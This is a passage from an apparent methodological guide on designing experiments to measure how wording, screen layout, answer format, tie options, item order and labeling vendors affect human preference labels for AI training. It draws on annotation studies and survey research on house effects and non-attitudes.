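Collecting more labels from each annotator soon stops helping, and the experiment needs at least 20 annotators per arm however many labels each one gives. The developer should replace the assumed correlation of 0.05 with an estimate from a pilot study. Using the same pairs in both arms makes the comparison somewhat more precise than calculated here, but if the effect varies a lot from pair to pair, the developer will also need more pairs.

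In the driving game, nine people answered each question and gave about 48 labels each. At a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 3.4 and the margin of error on the ten-point shift would be about 12 points. The published significance test for that shift treated every choice as independent, so the result is weaker than it looks. Dandekar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing averages of each person's answers.

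Testing whether the wording affects two groups differently takes a bigger experiment. Detecting a ten-point difference between its effects on younger and older annotators, for example, requires about four times as many people in total as detecting a ten-point effect across all annotators. A researcher who suspects that an apparent generation gap comes from the instructions needs to plan for the larger sample from the start.

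### Average answers and the spread of answers

Wording can change how much annotators disagree without changing the average answer. Suppose annotators judge two pairs of responses. Under one wording, half of them choose the longer response in each pair. Under another, everyone chooses the longer response in the first pair and the shorter one in the second. The longer response wins half the time under both wordings, but two annotators agree on 50% of pairs under the first and 100% under the second. The detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues strongly affected agreement in this way.

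Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. For clothing and online comments, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the two questions differed by about ten points on a typical item in the share of people reporting a violation. The average difference was under eight points because some items differed in the opposite direction. A developer should therefore compare the arms pair by pair as well as overall.

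Conversely, a clear shift in the average may account for very little disagreement. Suppose that for every pair, 45% of annotators choose the longer response under one wording and 55% do under the other. Two annotators given the same wording then agree 50.5% of the time, and pooling equal numbers of labels from both wordings lowers agreement only to 50%. The experiment described above could detect this shift, but nearly all the disagreement in the pooled data would have some other cause.

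To test for a change in spread, the developer can calculate the average agreement on each pair within each arm and take the difference between the arms. A computer then randomly reassigns the annotators to the two arms several thousand times, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of these reassignments produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the wording probably changed how much annotators agree.

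## Test the screen, the answer format and the order of tasks

A split ballot can also keep the definitions and guidelines the same and vary only how annotators work through them. For example, a developer might put two questions on one screen or on two, ask for ratings instead of comparisons, or add a button for ties. Each of these changes can affect the labels, but their effect is easy to overestimate because annotators also disagree when they use identical screens.

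### Five layouts with the same definitions

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone completed a tutorial with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people in each layout.

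| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

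The largest gaps, about seven points for each label, are much larger than chance would explain. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two versions with two screens per tweet is less certain, although Kern and colleagues report it as significant. Its margin of error would be about 1.3 points if all the labels were independent, and is probably larger because each annotator gave about 49 of them.

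Annotators label more tweets as hate speech as the hate speech question becomes more separate from the one about offensive language. Perhaps they mainly want to register that a tweet is nasty. If they see both labels, they can tick "offensive", but if they see only a hate speech question, answering yes is their only way to object. Kern and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, annotators who see only a question about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful will also use it to complain about rudeness.

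Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which some effects went the other way. People who saw both labels on one screen marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive, compared with 35.4% or 33.8% when the questions had separate screens. In the newer experiment, people who saw a single screen marked the smallest share of tweets as offensive. In both experiments, people labeled more tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, but the difference was 7.3 points in the earlier one and less than two points in the newer one. Layout effects, like wording effects, evidently don't carry over from one experiment to another.

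Kern and colleagues measured agreement between layouts by comparing the majority label for each tweet. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 to 0.60. Each majority came from only three people, and two groups of three would disagree on some tweets even if they used the same screen. The experiment had no duplicate group to measure that disagreement, so the effect of the layout is uncertain. The results for offensive language are easier to interpret. Alpha was 0.70 to 0.74 among the four layouts that separated the questions, but 0.63 to 0.66 between those layouts and the single screen.

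### Effects on trained models

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that annotators marked and its accuracy on tweets that they didn't, so random guessing scores 50%. On test labels from all five layouts combined, models trained to detect offensive language scored 77.2% with single-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% with the others. Models trained to detect hate speech scored between 68.1% and 70.4%.

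The models also made different predictions. For offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the models trained on labels from the four layouts with separate questions, but 0.68 to 0.75 between those models and the one trained on single-screen labels. Training averages out much of the randomness in individual labels, so this gap is better evidence of a systematic difference than the disagreement between majority labels.

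Yet matching the layout of the training and test labels gave no advantage. If models had learned a different idea of hate speech from each layout, each model should have predicted new labels from its own layout better than the other models did. Ordinary disagreement in the test labels may have hidden a small advantage. This result gives developers no reason to expect better scores from matching the layouts, but they still need to use one layout consistently when they compare rates over time.

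### Rating responses or comparing them

Asking people to rate responses one at a time instead of comparing them changes the task more than rearranging the screen does, even if the definition of quality stays the same. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people rated each response from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs and could declare a tie. Both groups had the same guidance to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

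The researchers combined three people's labels in each format, turned the ratings into preferences by checking which response scored higher, and counted mismatches between the two formats. They report that the formats disagreed 58% of the time for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, which also labeled pairs in both formats, but their tables imply that these two figures are swapped. The table below shows the results for people.

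| Preference from ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the two formats produced opposite winners. Ratings produced more ties (40.8% of pairs) than direct comparisons did (30.9%). One likely reason is that someone who gives both carpet answers a 6 may still slightly prefer one, and only a comparison can record that.

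The mismatch between formats also needs to be compared with ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three other people's, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the table shows 63.1% agreement between formats, which is the 40.6% of pairs that matched plus half of the 45.0% where only one format gave a tie. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and winners would score about 56%.

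By this measure, changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the person. The comparison is rough because one person's choice is noisier than the majority choice of three people. The majority choices of two such groups using the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the format may have had some effect, but much less than a mismatch of nearly 60% suggests.

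GPT-3.5 produced both sets of labels with its sampling randomness turned off, and it still reversed its preference in 8.9% of pairs. Differences between annotators can't explain these reversals, because the same model produced both sets.

### When the evaluation uses the same format

Bansal and colleagues next trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, some on ratings and some on comparisons. They used each type of reward model to choose the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 prompts. People then judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model improved Alpaca's win rate.

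| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The paper concludes that an evaluation favors models trained with the same format. Only half of this result is well supported, because a 0.7-point lead is far too small to distinguish from chance with 553 prompts. However, the large advantage of training on comparisons did disappear when people gave ratings. A developer choosing between two models should therefore check whether the same model wins in both formats.

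### The same people in both formats

Bansal and colleagues used different people for ratings and comparisons, so some of the mismatches they found may come from differences between the two groups. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this by having the same students do both tasks on the same pairs at different times. They deliberately kept the instructions general and didn't define "quality".

| Labels compared | Same choice | Opposite choices | Weighted kappa |
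|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, at least one label was a tie. Weighted kappa counts two opposite choices as a worse disagreement than one tie and one choice of a winner.

People agreed with each other about as much in one format as in the other, so the results don't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. People who changed format matched their own earlier choices only slightly more often than they matched another person using the same format, though ordinary inconsistency probably explains part of this.

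Annotators mostly disagreed about different pairs in the ratings than in the comparisons, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2. Pooling the ratings and comparisons barely raised agreement, with an alpha of 0.45 for the pooled labels and 0.44 for comparisons alone.

### Ties and forced choices

Buyl and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely let people express indifference, because a tie seems to contain no useful information about the two responses. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but removed them before training their comparison-based reward model. Removing a tie loses one label, but if ties are forbidden, someone who is indifferent has to pick a response, and that choice may look like a real preference.

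Suppose two annotators have identical tastes. Both consider the same 30% of pairs equally good and have the same preference in the other 70%. If they can declare ties, they agree on every pair. If they must pick a winner and choose at random when they have no preference, they agree on 70% plus half of the remaining 30%, or 85%. The 15% disagreement looks like a difference in taste but comes entirely from the lack of a tie option.

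A forced choice can also create false agreement. If both annotators break ties by picking the longer response, they agree on every pair again, but 30% of the labels now record a preference for length that neither of them has. A developer could mistake this tie-breaking habit for a widespread preference for detail.

"Equally good" and "I can't judge" should be separate options. An annotator who knows nothing about bleach and wool may be unable to compare two answers about cleaning a carpet, which is different from finding them equally useful. Polling organizations differ in how often they record "don't know", so a developer comparing vendors should make sure the vendors offer the same options and handle them the same way.

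### Which response comes first

Survey researchers have tested the order of answer options far more often than AI developers have. *Response Order Effects In Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, each of which reversed the order of two answers for a random half of the sample. In 19.2% of the experiments, people chose an answer significantly more often when it came last. In 1.8%, they chose it significantly more often when it came first, which is no more than chance would produce. On average, an answer gained 2.2 percentage points from coming last.

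The effect was larger when questions were hard to understand or the answers were full sentences. It averaged 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.6 among those with some college education. On the phone, people are still thinking about the last option when they answer. On a screen, they usually start with the first option, look mainly for reasons to choose it, and may stop there if it seems good enough. People should therefore choose the first option more often on a screen, and Holbrook and colleagues note that earlier experiments found this pattern only when people read the options.

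Human preference labels show little sign of bias from the order of the responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* randomized the positions of two responses and found no significant bias toward either position. In data analyzed in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Language models judging the responses favored the second one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Developers who mix human and AI labels without randomizing the order could mistake this bias for a difference between human and machine values.

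Even if annotators choose the left response 50% of the time on average, some may favor the response on the left and others the one on the right, which would cause disagreement. A developer who records the position of each response can check each annotator for this bias.

### What annotators read before they choose

For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people judged pairs of responses on a screen that blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. People often skipped the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. In 54% of cases, they went back to a section they had already read, most often in the response they eventually chose. People who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with others more often, which could be a sign that they found the choice difficult.

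People read almost the same amount of text whether they agreed or disagreed. Skipping can still do harm, because people who all miss the same warning about bleach at the end of a long answer about carpets may agree for the wrong reason. The blurred screen also slowed reading, so people may skip different amounts on an ordinary screen.

Some interfaces make the end of a response even easier to miss. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts long responses in boxes that people have to scroll. It also records where they look and where their mouse pointer is about ten times a second, so researchers can check how far people read.

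Asking annotators to explain their choices doesn't reliably show whether they read carefully. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 200 trials with 50 people. Some people didn't object and gave reasons for preferring the response they had just rejected.

### The order of questions and tasks

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In the General Social Survey, people were about 11 points less likely to say that most people can be trusted when the question followed several about crime. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, searched more than 500 of the survey's variables for such effects and judged 11 or 12 to be real, with an average size of 7.5 points. Smith quotes Schuman and Presser's earlier conclusion that order effects are "evidently not pervasive" but "not rare either".

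The rate is probably higher for questions about closely related subjects, because the survey kept most of these in a fixed order and couldn't detect order effects among them. Smith also found that questions are more prone to order effects if they are very general, contain ambiguous terms, or ask for a judgment that people haven't already formed. "Which response is better?" has all three problems, so preference labels may be more sensitive to order than answers to a typical survey question.

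Question order can also mainly affect people who gave a particular answer to the earlier question. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith gives an example about confidence in major companies. Among people who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, 22.6% had a great deal of confidence if they answered the confidence question first, but only 11.9% did if it came after that statement and similar ones. Among people who disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 38.9%. Similarly, asking whether each response is safe before asking which is better might affect only the annotators who noticed a safety problem. The average change across all annotators would then understate the effect on them.

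The order of the items can also affect the labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so order effects may explain some of their disagreement. This is only one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

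A task given before labeling can also affect the labels. In *Activating the Annotator*, people who first drew on their own life experience rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 in the control group.

### Which variants to test first

Developers can estimate position effects from ordinary production data, without a separate experiment, if they randomize the order of responses and pairs for each annotator and store the positions with the labels.

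Other changes need random assignment, preferably with a duplicate group. The developer gives the current screen to two groups of labelers and the new screen to a third. If the majority labels of the first two groups match on 75% of pairs, and the third group's match theirs on 74%, the new screen has probably changed little. Without the duplicate group, the developer might attribute the entire 26% mismatch to the new screen.

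The following order puts cheap changes with a plausible effect on training data first:

1. **Tie options.** Compare a forced choice with a version that offers "equally good" and "I can't judge". Ties caused about three-quarters of the mismatches between formats in the data from Bansal and colleagues, and adding two buttons costs almost nothing.
2. **One screen or several.** If annotators judge helpfulness, safety and overall quality, compare putting all the questions together with asking them separately. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs fewer clicks, and it produced the lowest rates of both labels in their experiment.
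3. **The place of the overall question.** Ask which response is better before the specific questions for one group and after them for another. Compare the results separately for annotators who did and didn't report a problem with either response.
4. **Ratings or comparisons.** Test this before merging datasets that used different formats. It costs more because some people need to repeat the task in the same format to show how much they would have changed their answers anyway.
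5. **Scrolling boxes.** Compare them with a screen that shows each response in full. Include pairs in which an important error or warning comes at the end, since these are where skipping should matter most.
6. **AI suggestions.** This test belongs at the top of the list for any developer that shows annotators a suggested label, because they may rely on it instead of judging for themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) offers a useful design with four versions: no suggestions, "Suggested tags", "Suggested tags from AI", and labels already highlighted in the text. Comparing the two kinds of suggested tags would show whether annotators respond differently when they know that the suggestions come from AI.

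## Compare vendors on the same task

Two vendors can return different labels even when a developer gives them the same instructions and screen. Survey researchers call this a house effect, a systematic difference between the results of two organizations that ask the same question of the same population. They have compared polling organizations for decades, and some of the gaps they found turned out to have other causes.

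### House effects in opinion polls

In the 1970s, Harris polls and the General Social Survey gave conflicting pictures of Americans' confidence in their leaders. To find out whether survey organizations themselves cause such conflicts, Smith (*In Search of House Effects*, 1978) looked for cases where two organizations had asked the same question at about the same time. Smith found 33 comparisons between the General Social Survey and Gallup, Roper or the University of Michigan with surveys taken within five months of each other.

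Ten of the 33 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce one or two. But seven of the ten came from just two pairs of surveys, and some had explanations unrelated to who ran the survey. When people were asked how they had voted in 1968, the Michigan survey found 6.5 points more for Nixon than the General Social Survey did. Michigan's question named Nixon first, while the General Social Survey's named Humphrey first, and people choose the first name more often. Roper found 13.1 points less support for environmental spending in December 1973 than the General Social Survey found the following March. The oil embargo was at its height in December, when energy was a top news story on 15 days, compared with one day in March.

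The clearest house effect was in "don't know" answers, which Roper recorded more often on all ten questions about government spending. A difference in "don't know" rates can by itself make opinion look different. Suppose that in each of two samples, half of those with an opinion want more spending. If 10% of the first sample and 3% of the second say they don't know, 45% of the first and 48.5% of the second will say they want more. When Smith removed the "don't knows", the gap on spending for big cities fell from 6.7 points to 2.7.

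Smith concluded that house effects were not a large and systemic problem, but the samples may have been too small to detect moderate ones. With about 1,500 people per survey, a gap on an evenly divided question had to reach about five points to count as significant.

A developer who finds a gap between two vendors' labels should first check that both vendors used the same wording, answer options and coding rules, and that they worked in the same weeks. If one worked in March and the other in September, the models that wrote the responses had probably changed.

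### Gaps that survive identical instructions

Smith had to rely on surveys that others had designed. Schumann, Shamon and Hake (2019), in *The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys*, ran a more controlled test. They hired two German agencies to conduct about 1,000 telephone interviews each in 2015, 2016 and 2017 on Germany's shift to renewable energy. Both agencies received the same questionnaire, interviewer instructions and sampling instructions, and neither knew about the other.

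The agencies' results still differed significantly in 10 of 24 comparisons of average ratings and 10 of 15 comparisons of yes-or-no answers. The largest yes-or-no gap was nearly 19 points. The gaps mostly went in the same direction, so they were not random errors. Someone who switched agencies between years could have mistaken the difference for a change in public opinion.

Schumann and colleagues suspect that the agencies trained their interviewers differently. The agencies may also have reached different people, since in 2016 about 23% of eligible people responded to one and 18% to the other. A third possibility is that the northern agency's data were poor. Across age and 19 attitude questions, no correlation in its data was above 0.14, which is surprisingly low because people who like one kind of renewable energy usually like others. Careless interviewing or a data-handling error could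 have weakened the correlations, although the researchers found no duplicated interviews.

The same check works for preference labels. If helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at one vendor but hardly at all at another, the developer should investigate the quality of the work before concluding that the second vendor's annotators value different things.

### How vendor practices change disagreement

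Labeling vendors can affect answers in more ways than pollsters can, because they also train labelers, check their work and dismiss them. The table gives the likely effect of common practices on apparent diversity, which is all the disagreement visible in a dataset. Most of these effects are predicted from how each practice works rather than measured.

| Practice | Apparent diversity within one vendor | Reason |
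|---|---|---|
| Recruiting from many backgrounds | Higher | People differ more in taste, knowledge and how they read the instructions |
| Qualification tests | Lower | People who judge differently from the test's authors never start |
| Training and feedback | Lower | Annotators learn one reading of the guidelines |
| Gold questions, which have a preset answer | Lower | The vendor can catch careless people, but also people with a different taste if the answer is debatable |
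| Low pay per item or speed targets | Usually higher | Rushed people make more random choices |
| Review to consensus | Lower | A reviewer or group replaces individual answers |
| Removing dissenting annotators | Lower | Minority answers disappear, whether careless or sincere |

Practices that reduce disagreement among each vendor's labelers can increase disagreement between vendors, for example if one vendor trains its labelers to penalize padding and another trains its own to reward thoroughness.

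Training can be intensive. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, says annotators received individual reports and group debriefings to help them "align interpretations of task guidelines". Such debriefings suit prescriptive labeling, but in descriptive labeling they could hide real differences of opinion.

Speed targets can also lower disagreement if every annotator adopts the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful conditions at a vendor might also shift many annotators' choices in the same direction. Averaging their labels wouldn't remove the shift, and agreement checks wouldn't detect it. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

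Discarding labels that disagree can make agreement figures almost meaningless. Suppose five people flip coins to choose between two responses. At least three will always match, so a vendor that keeps the three closest labels will report perfect agreement. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 by a similar rule, on a scale with more options. Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for the individual ratings, whereas NVIDIA reports 0.878 for the filtered rankings. The two figures come from different tasks, so the share of the gap due to filtering is unknown.

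Removing annotators can also change the majority's answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should ask each vendor for all the original labels, including those from annotators it later removed.

### Choosing annotators who agree with the developer

OpenAI screened labelers for InstructGPT by how well they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared the answers with the researchers' own. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. This was a demanding standard, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

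Another part of the screening could have made the group more varied. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech.

Screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for an unscreened group from the same vendors. If screening makes annotators more alike, the screened group should have agreed more often. But the gap doesn't show that screening increased diversity. The unscreened group produced no training data, so the two groups may have judged different responses under different priorities.

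Ouyang and colleagues also divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The contractors evidently had similar preferences, but they had all passed the same screening, so the test can't show what the rejected candidates would have preferred.

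Meta used a stricter test for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates graded and ranked responses in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26, and this was one of four tests. If the questions are independent, someone who agrees with the team 90% of the time has about an 81% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 80% of the time has a 23% chance. The test therefore excludes most people whose judgment differs even moderately from the team's.

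Anthropic, by contrast, favored prolific workers for HH-RLHF and did not filter them by agreement, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose. Comparing agreement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's data would therefore partly compare how the two companies selected workers. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and later models. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says it uses several data work platforms and describes the kinds of tasks they do.

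### Experiments with several providers

The best comparison of annotation companies used medical images. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) gave 4,050 frames from videos of keyhole surgery to four companies and to workers on Mechanical Turk. Each annotator outlined the surgical instruments using either text-only instructions of 168 or 446 words, or instructions of 961 words with pictures. The 924 annotators produced 57,648 outlined images.

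About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, while the companies produced no spam. Among the remaining images, every company's share without severe errors was more than twice that of Mechanical Turk. The companies were also cheaper, costing 24.5% to 81.5% as much as Mechanical Turk.

Experienced reviewers at the companies checked and corrected the outlines, but this made little difference. With the two longer sets of instructions, review left the median accuracy score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions improved accuracy much more than review did. Rädsch and colleagues gave the shortest instructions first and the longest last, so something else that changed between rounds could have contributed to the gains, but the gains were large and each round used different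 annotators.

This experiment measured accuracy rather than values, because an instrument has a correct outline, but it shows how a vendor's quality problems could look like diverse preferences. Suppose careful annotators agree on 80% of comparisons. If one label in five is a random click, two labels for the same comparison will agree only 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 69% of the time, and the extra disagreement will come from the random clicks rather than from different preferences.

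*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a smaller test that did use preference labels. Two groups judged the same 209 pairs of chatbot responses as better, worse or equal. Highly educated internal annotators with several rounds of training matched an AI's labels 64% of the time, while annotators hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. The 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from education, training or care. Some of the questions involved mathematics and logic, so knowledge probably mattered. Both groups worked for the same developer, and matching an AI's choices doesn't make a label correct.

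No published experiment appears to have had two commercial vendors label the same pairs of chatbot responses under the same instructions, so the size of house effects in preference data is unknown.

### Two vendors in one preference dataset

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset shows how hard it is to identify a vendor effect without such an experiment. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and a company called Translated supplied them for non-English tasks. Annotators compared responses on a scale from −3 to 3. In the final data, Scale AI's labels cluster near −2 and 2, which mean one response is "better", while Translated's cluster near zero.

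Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Comparing all the subsets with NVIDIA's previous dataset casts doubt on both explanations.

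| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Where labels cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Scale AI's annotators gave mostly mild preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, so the vendor alone doesn't explain the strong preferences in the code data. The source of the prompts doesn't explain them either, since the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the two projects, or coding answers may differ more in quality because some code doesn't work.

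The difference between the general and multilingual labels may not be cultural. About 57% of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States, compared with 6% for multilingual tasks, so an analyst might conclude that Americans express stronger opinions about AI. But only 25% of the annotators for coding tasks were in the United States, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt, and their labels cluster in the same places as those for general tasks.

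The cause matters because NVIDIA excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward model training. If Translated's annotators had merely learned to use the scale more cautiously, this rule would discard more of their judgments even when they had a clear favorite.

### Give both vendors both wordings

To compare vendors properly, a developer gives each one the same response pairs and randomly assigns each vendor's annotators to one of two wordings of the question. The table uses hypothetical data to show how often annotators choose the longer response when the developer asks which is "more complete" or "easier to use".

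| | "More complete" | "Easier to use" |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 62% | 48% |
| Vendor 2 | 56% | 42% |

The wording changes the result by 14 points at each vendor, and the vendors differ by six points under each wording. If the developer had collected only "more complete" labels from Vendor 1 and only "easier to use" labels from Vendor 2, it would have seen 62% and 42%, and might have attributed the whole 20-point gap to the vendors.

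The design also shows whether clearer instructions would help. If the vendors differ under a vague wording but not under a precise one, their annotators probably interpreted the vague wording differently. If the vendors differ under both, the cause could be other vendor practices or real differences between the people they recruit.

To run the comparison, the developer should:

1. Start both vendors in the same week, with the same software, answer options and rules for skipped items. As in the German study, don't tell either vendor about the other.
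2. Send the answers to annotators' questions to both vendors, or answer no questions about the instructions, as Rädsch and colleagues did. Ask each vendor for its training materials and gold questions.
3. Collect every label before and after the vendor's own review. A gap that appears only afterward comes from the review, not from the annotators' first judgments.
4. Ask all annotators the same questions about age, gender, education, country and first language, and keep the answers with their labels.
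5. Compare the vendors overall and then among similar annotators, such as people of the same age group in the same country.

Demographic data matter because annotators are randomly assigned to wordings but not to vendors. If a six-point gap between vendors shrank to one point among people of the same age and education, that would suggest recruitment caused most of it. But similar people may still differ in ways the developer didn't record. For a stronger test, the developer could recruit one group of people and send a random half to each vendor for training and supervision. This would separate the effects of training and supervision from the effects of whom each vendor usually hires.

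### One vendor per country

Developers often need local vendors for different languages, which can make it impossible to tell a vendor effect from a cultural difference. Suppose Vendor 1 labels only in Country A, where annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, and Vendor 2 labels only in Country B, where they choose it 45% of the time. If the effects of country and vendor simply add up, the gap is

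$$60 - 45 = (c_A - c_B) + (v_1 - v_2)$$

where $c$ is the effect of the country and $v$ is the effect of the vendor, both in percentage points. The 15 points could come entirely from the countries or entirely from the vendors. The countries could also differ by 25 points while the vendors differ by 10 points in the opposite direction. There is one equation and two unknown differences, so more annotators or a more complex statistical model wouldn't help. Neither would recording ages and education, because every annotator in Country A still works for Vendor 1.

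The developer needs at least one vendor to work in both countries. Suppose Vendor 1 also labels the same pairs in Country B.

| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | No data |
| Country B | 55% | 45% |

Vendor 1's results differ by five points between the countries, and the two vendors differ by ten points within Country B. Two-thirds of the apparent cultural gap therefore came from the vendor. This assumes that Vendor 1 recruits and trains people the same way in both countries, which the developer should check, since local offices may have their own practices. It also assumes that the gap between the vendors would be the same in Country A, which the developer could test by having Vendor 2 label there too.

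A few hundred shared pairs may be enough if many annotators label them, and statistical methods can then use the overlap to adjust the rest of the dataset. If neither vendor can work in both countries, the developer can collect a smaller set of labels through a recruitment platform that operates in both.

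## Check whether annotators repeat their answers and read the criteria alike

An annotator may choose the short carpet answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday, even when the vendor, screen and instructions stay the same. If many annotators do this, they will also disagree with each other without holding settled views that conflict. Developers can measure how often annotators change their answers by showing them the same pair twice. Frequent changes can mean either that annotators have no opinion or that the question measures their opinion badly, and survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to tell which.

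### Answers without opinions

Philip Converse (1964) argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that many people who answer survey questions have no opinion to report. Researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Smith (1981) reviews the evidence in *Nonattitudes*. It came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers given two years apart had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. The correlations over four years were typically just as high, though they should have been lower if people had been changing their minds.

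Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people never change their opinion and the rest answer at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, and their third answer should be unrelated to their second. The model predicted the answers almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and fairly closely for others.

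However, people with stable preferences would produce the same pattern if the question were unreliable. The table compares two imaginary groups who answer a two-option question several times. In one group, half the people have a fixed opinion and half toss a coin. In the other, everyone has a favorite and picks it about 85% of the time.

| Result | Half guess | Everyone has a favorite |
|---|---|---|
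| First two answers match | 75% | 75% |
| Third answer matches the second, among people who switched | 50% | 50% |
| Third answer matches the second, among people who didn't switch | 83% | 83% |
| First four answers all match | 56% | 53% |

The result for switchers doesn't prove that they are guessing, because someone who leans toward A is as likely to answer A and then B as B and then A. The order of the answers therefore doesn't show which way the person leans. The two groups don't differ until the fourth round, and then by only three points. Showing annotators each pair two or three times is enough to measure how unstable their labels are, but not to tell whether they are guessing.

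Several researchers blamed the questions. In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose argued that answers can vary around a stable attitude. Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and wrote that "measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed that people's positions look much more stable when researchers average the answers to many questions on the same broad issue. For example, if two answers to one question have a correlation of 0.4, two averages of ten such questions would have a correlation of about 0.87, provided that the questions measure the same attitude and their errors are independent. In the same way, the share of long answers an annotator chooses across 200 pairs may be a much better measure of their taste in length than a single label.

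Another test is whether switchers' answers fit their other opinions, since random answers wouldn't. Erikson found that the average association between opinions on different issues was 0.60 among people who answered consistently and 0.29 among switchers, so the switchers were not all guessing. But Smith found that answers to the power and housing question were much less closely associated with opinions on other domestic issues among switchers (about 0.1) than among consistent people (over 0.4). Smith concluded that people range gradually from having no attitude to having a firm one.

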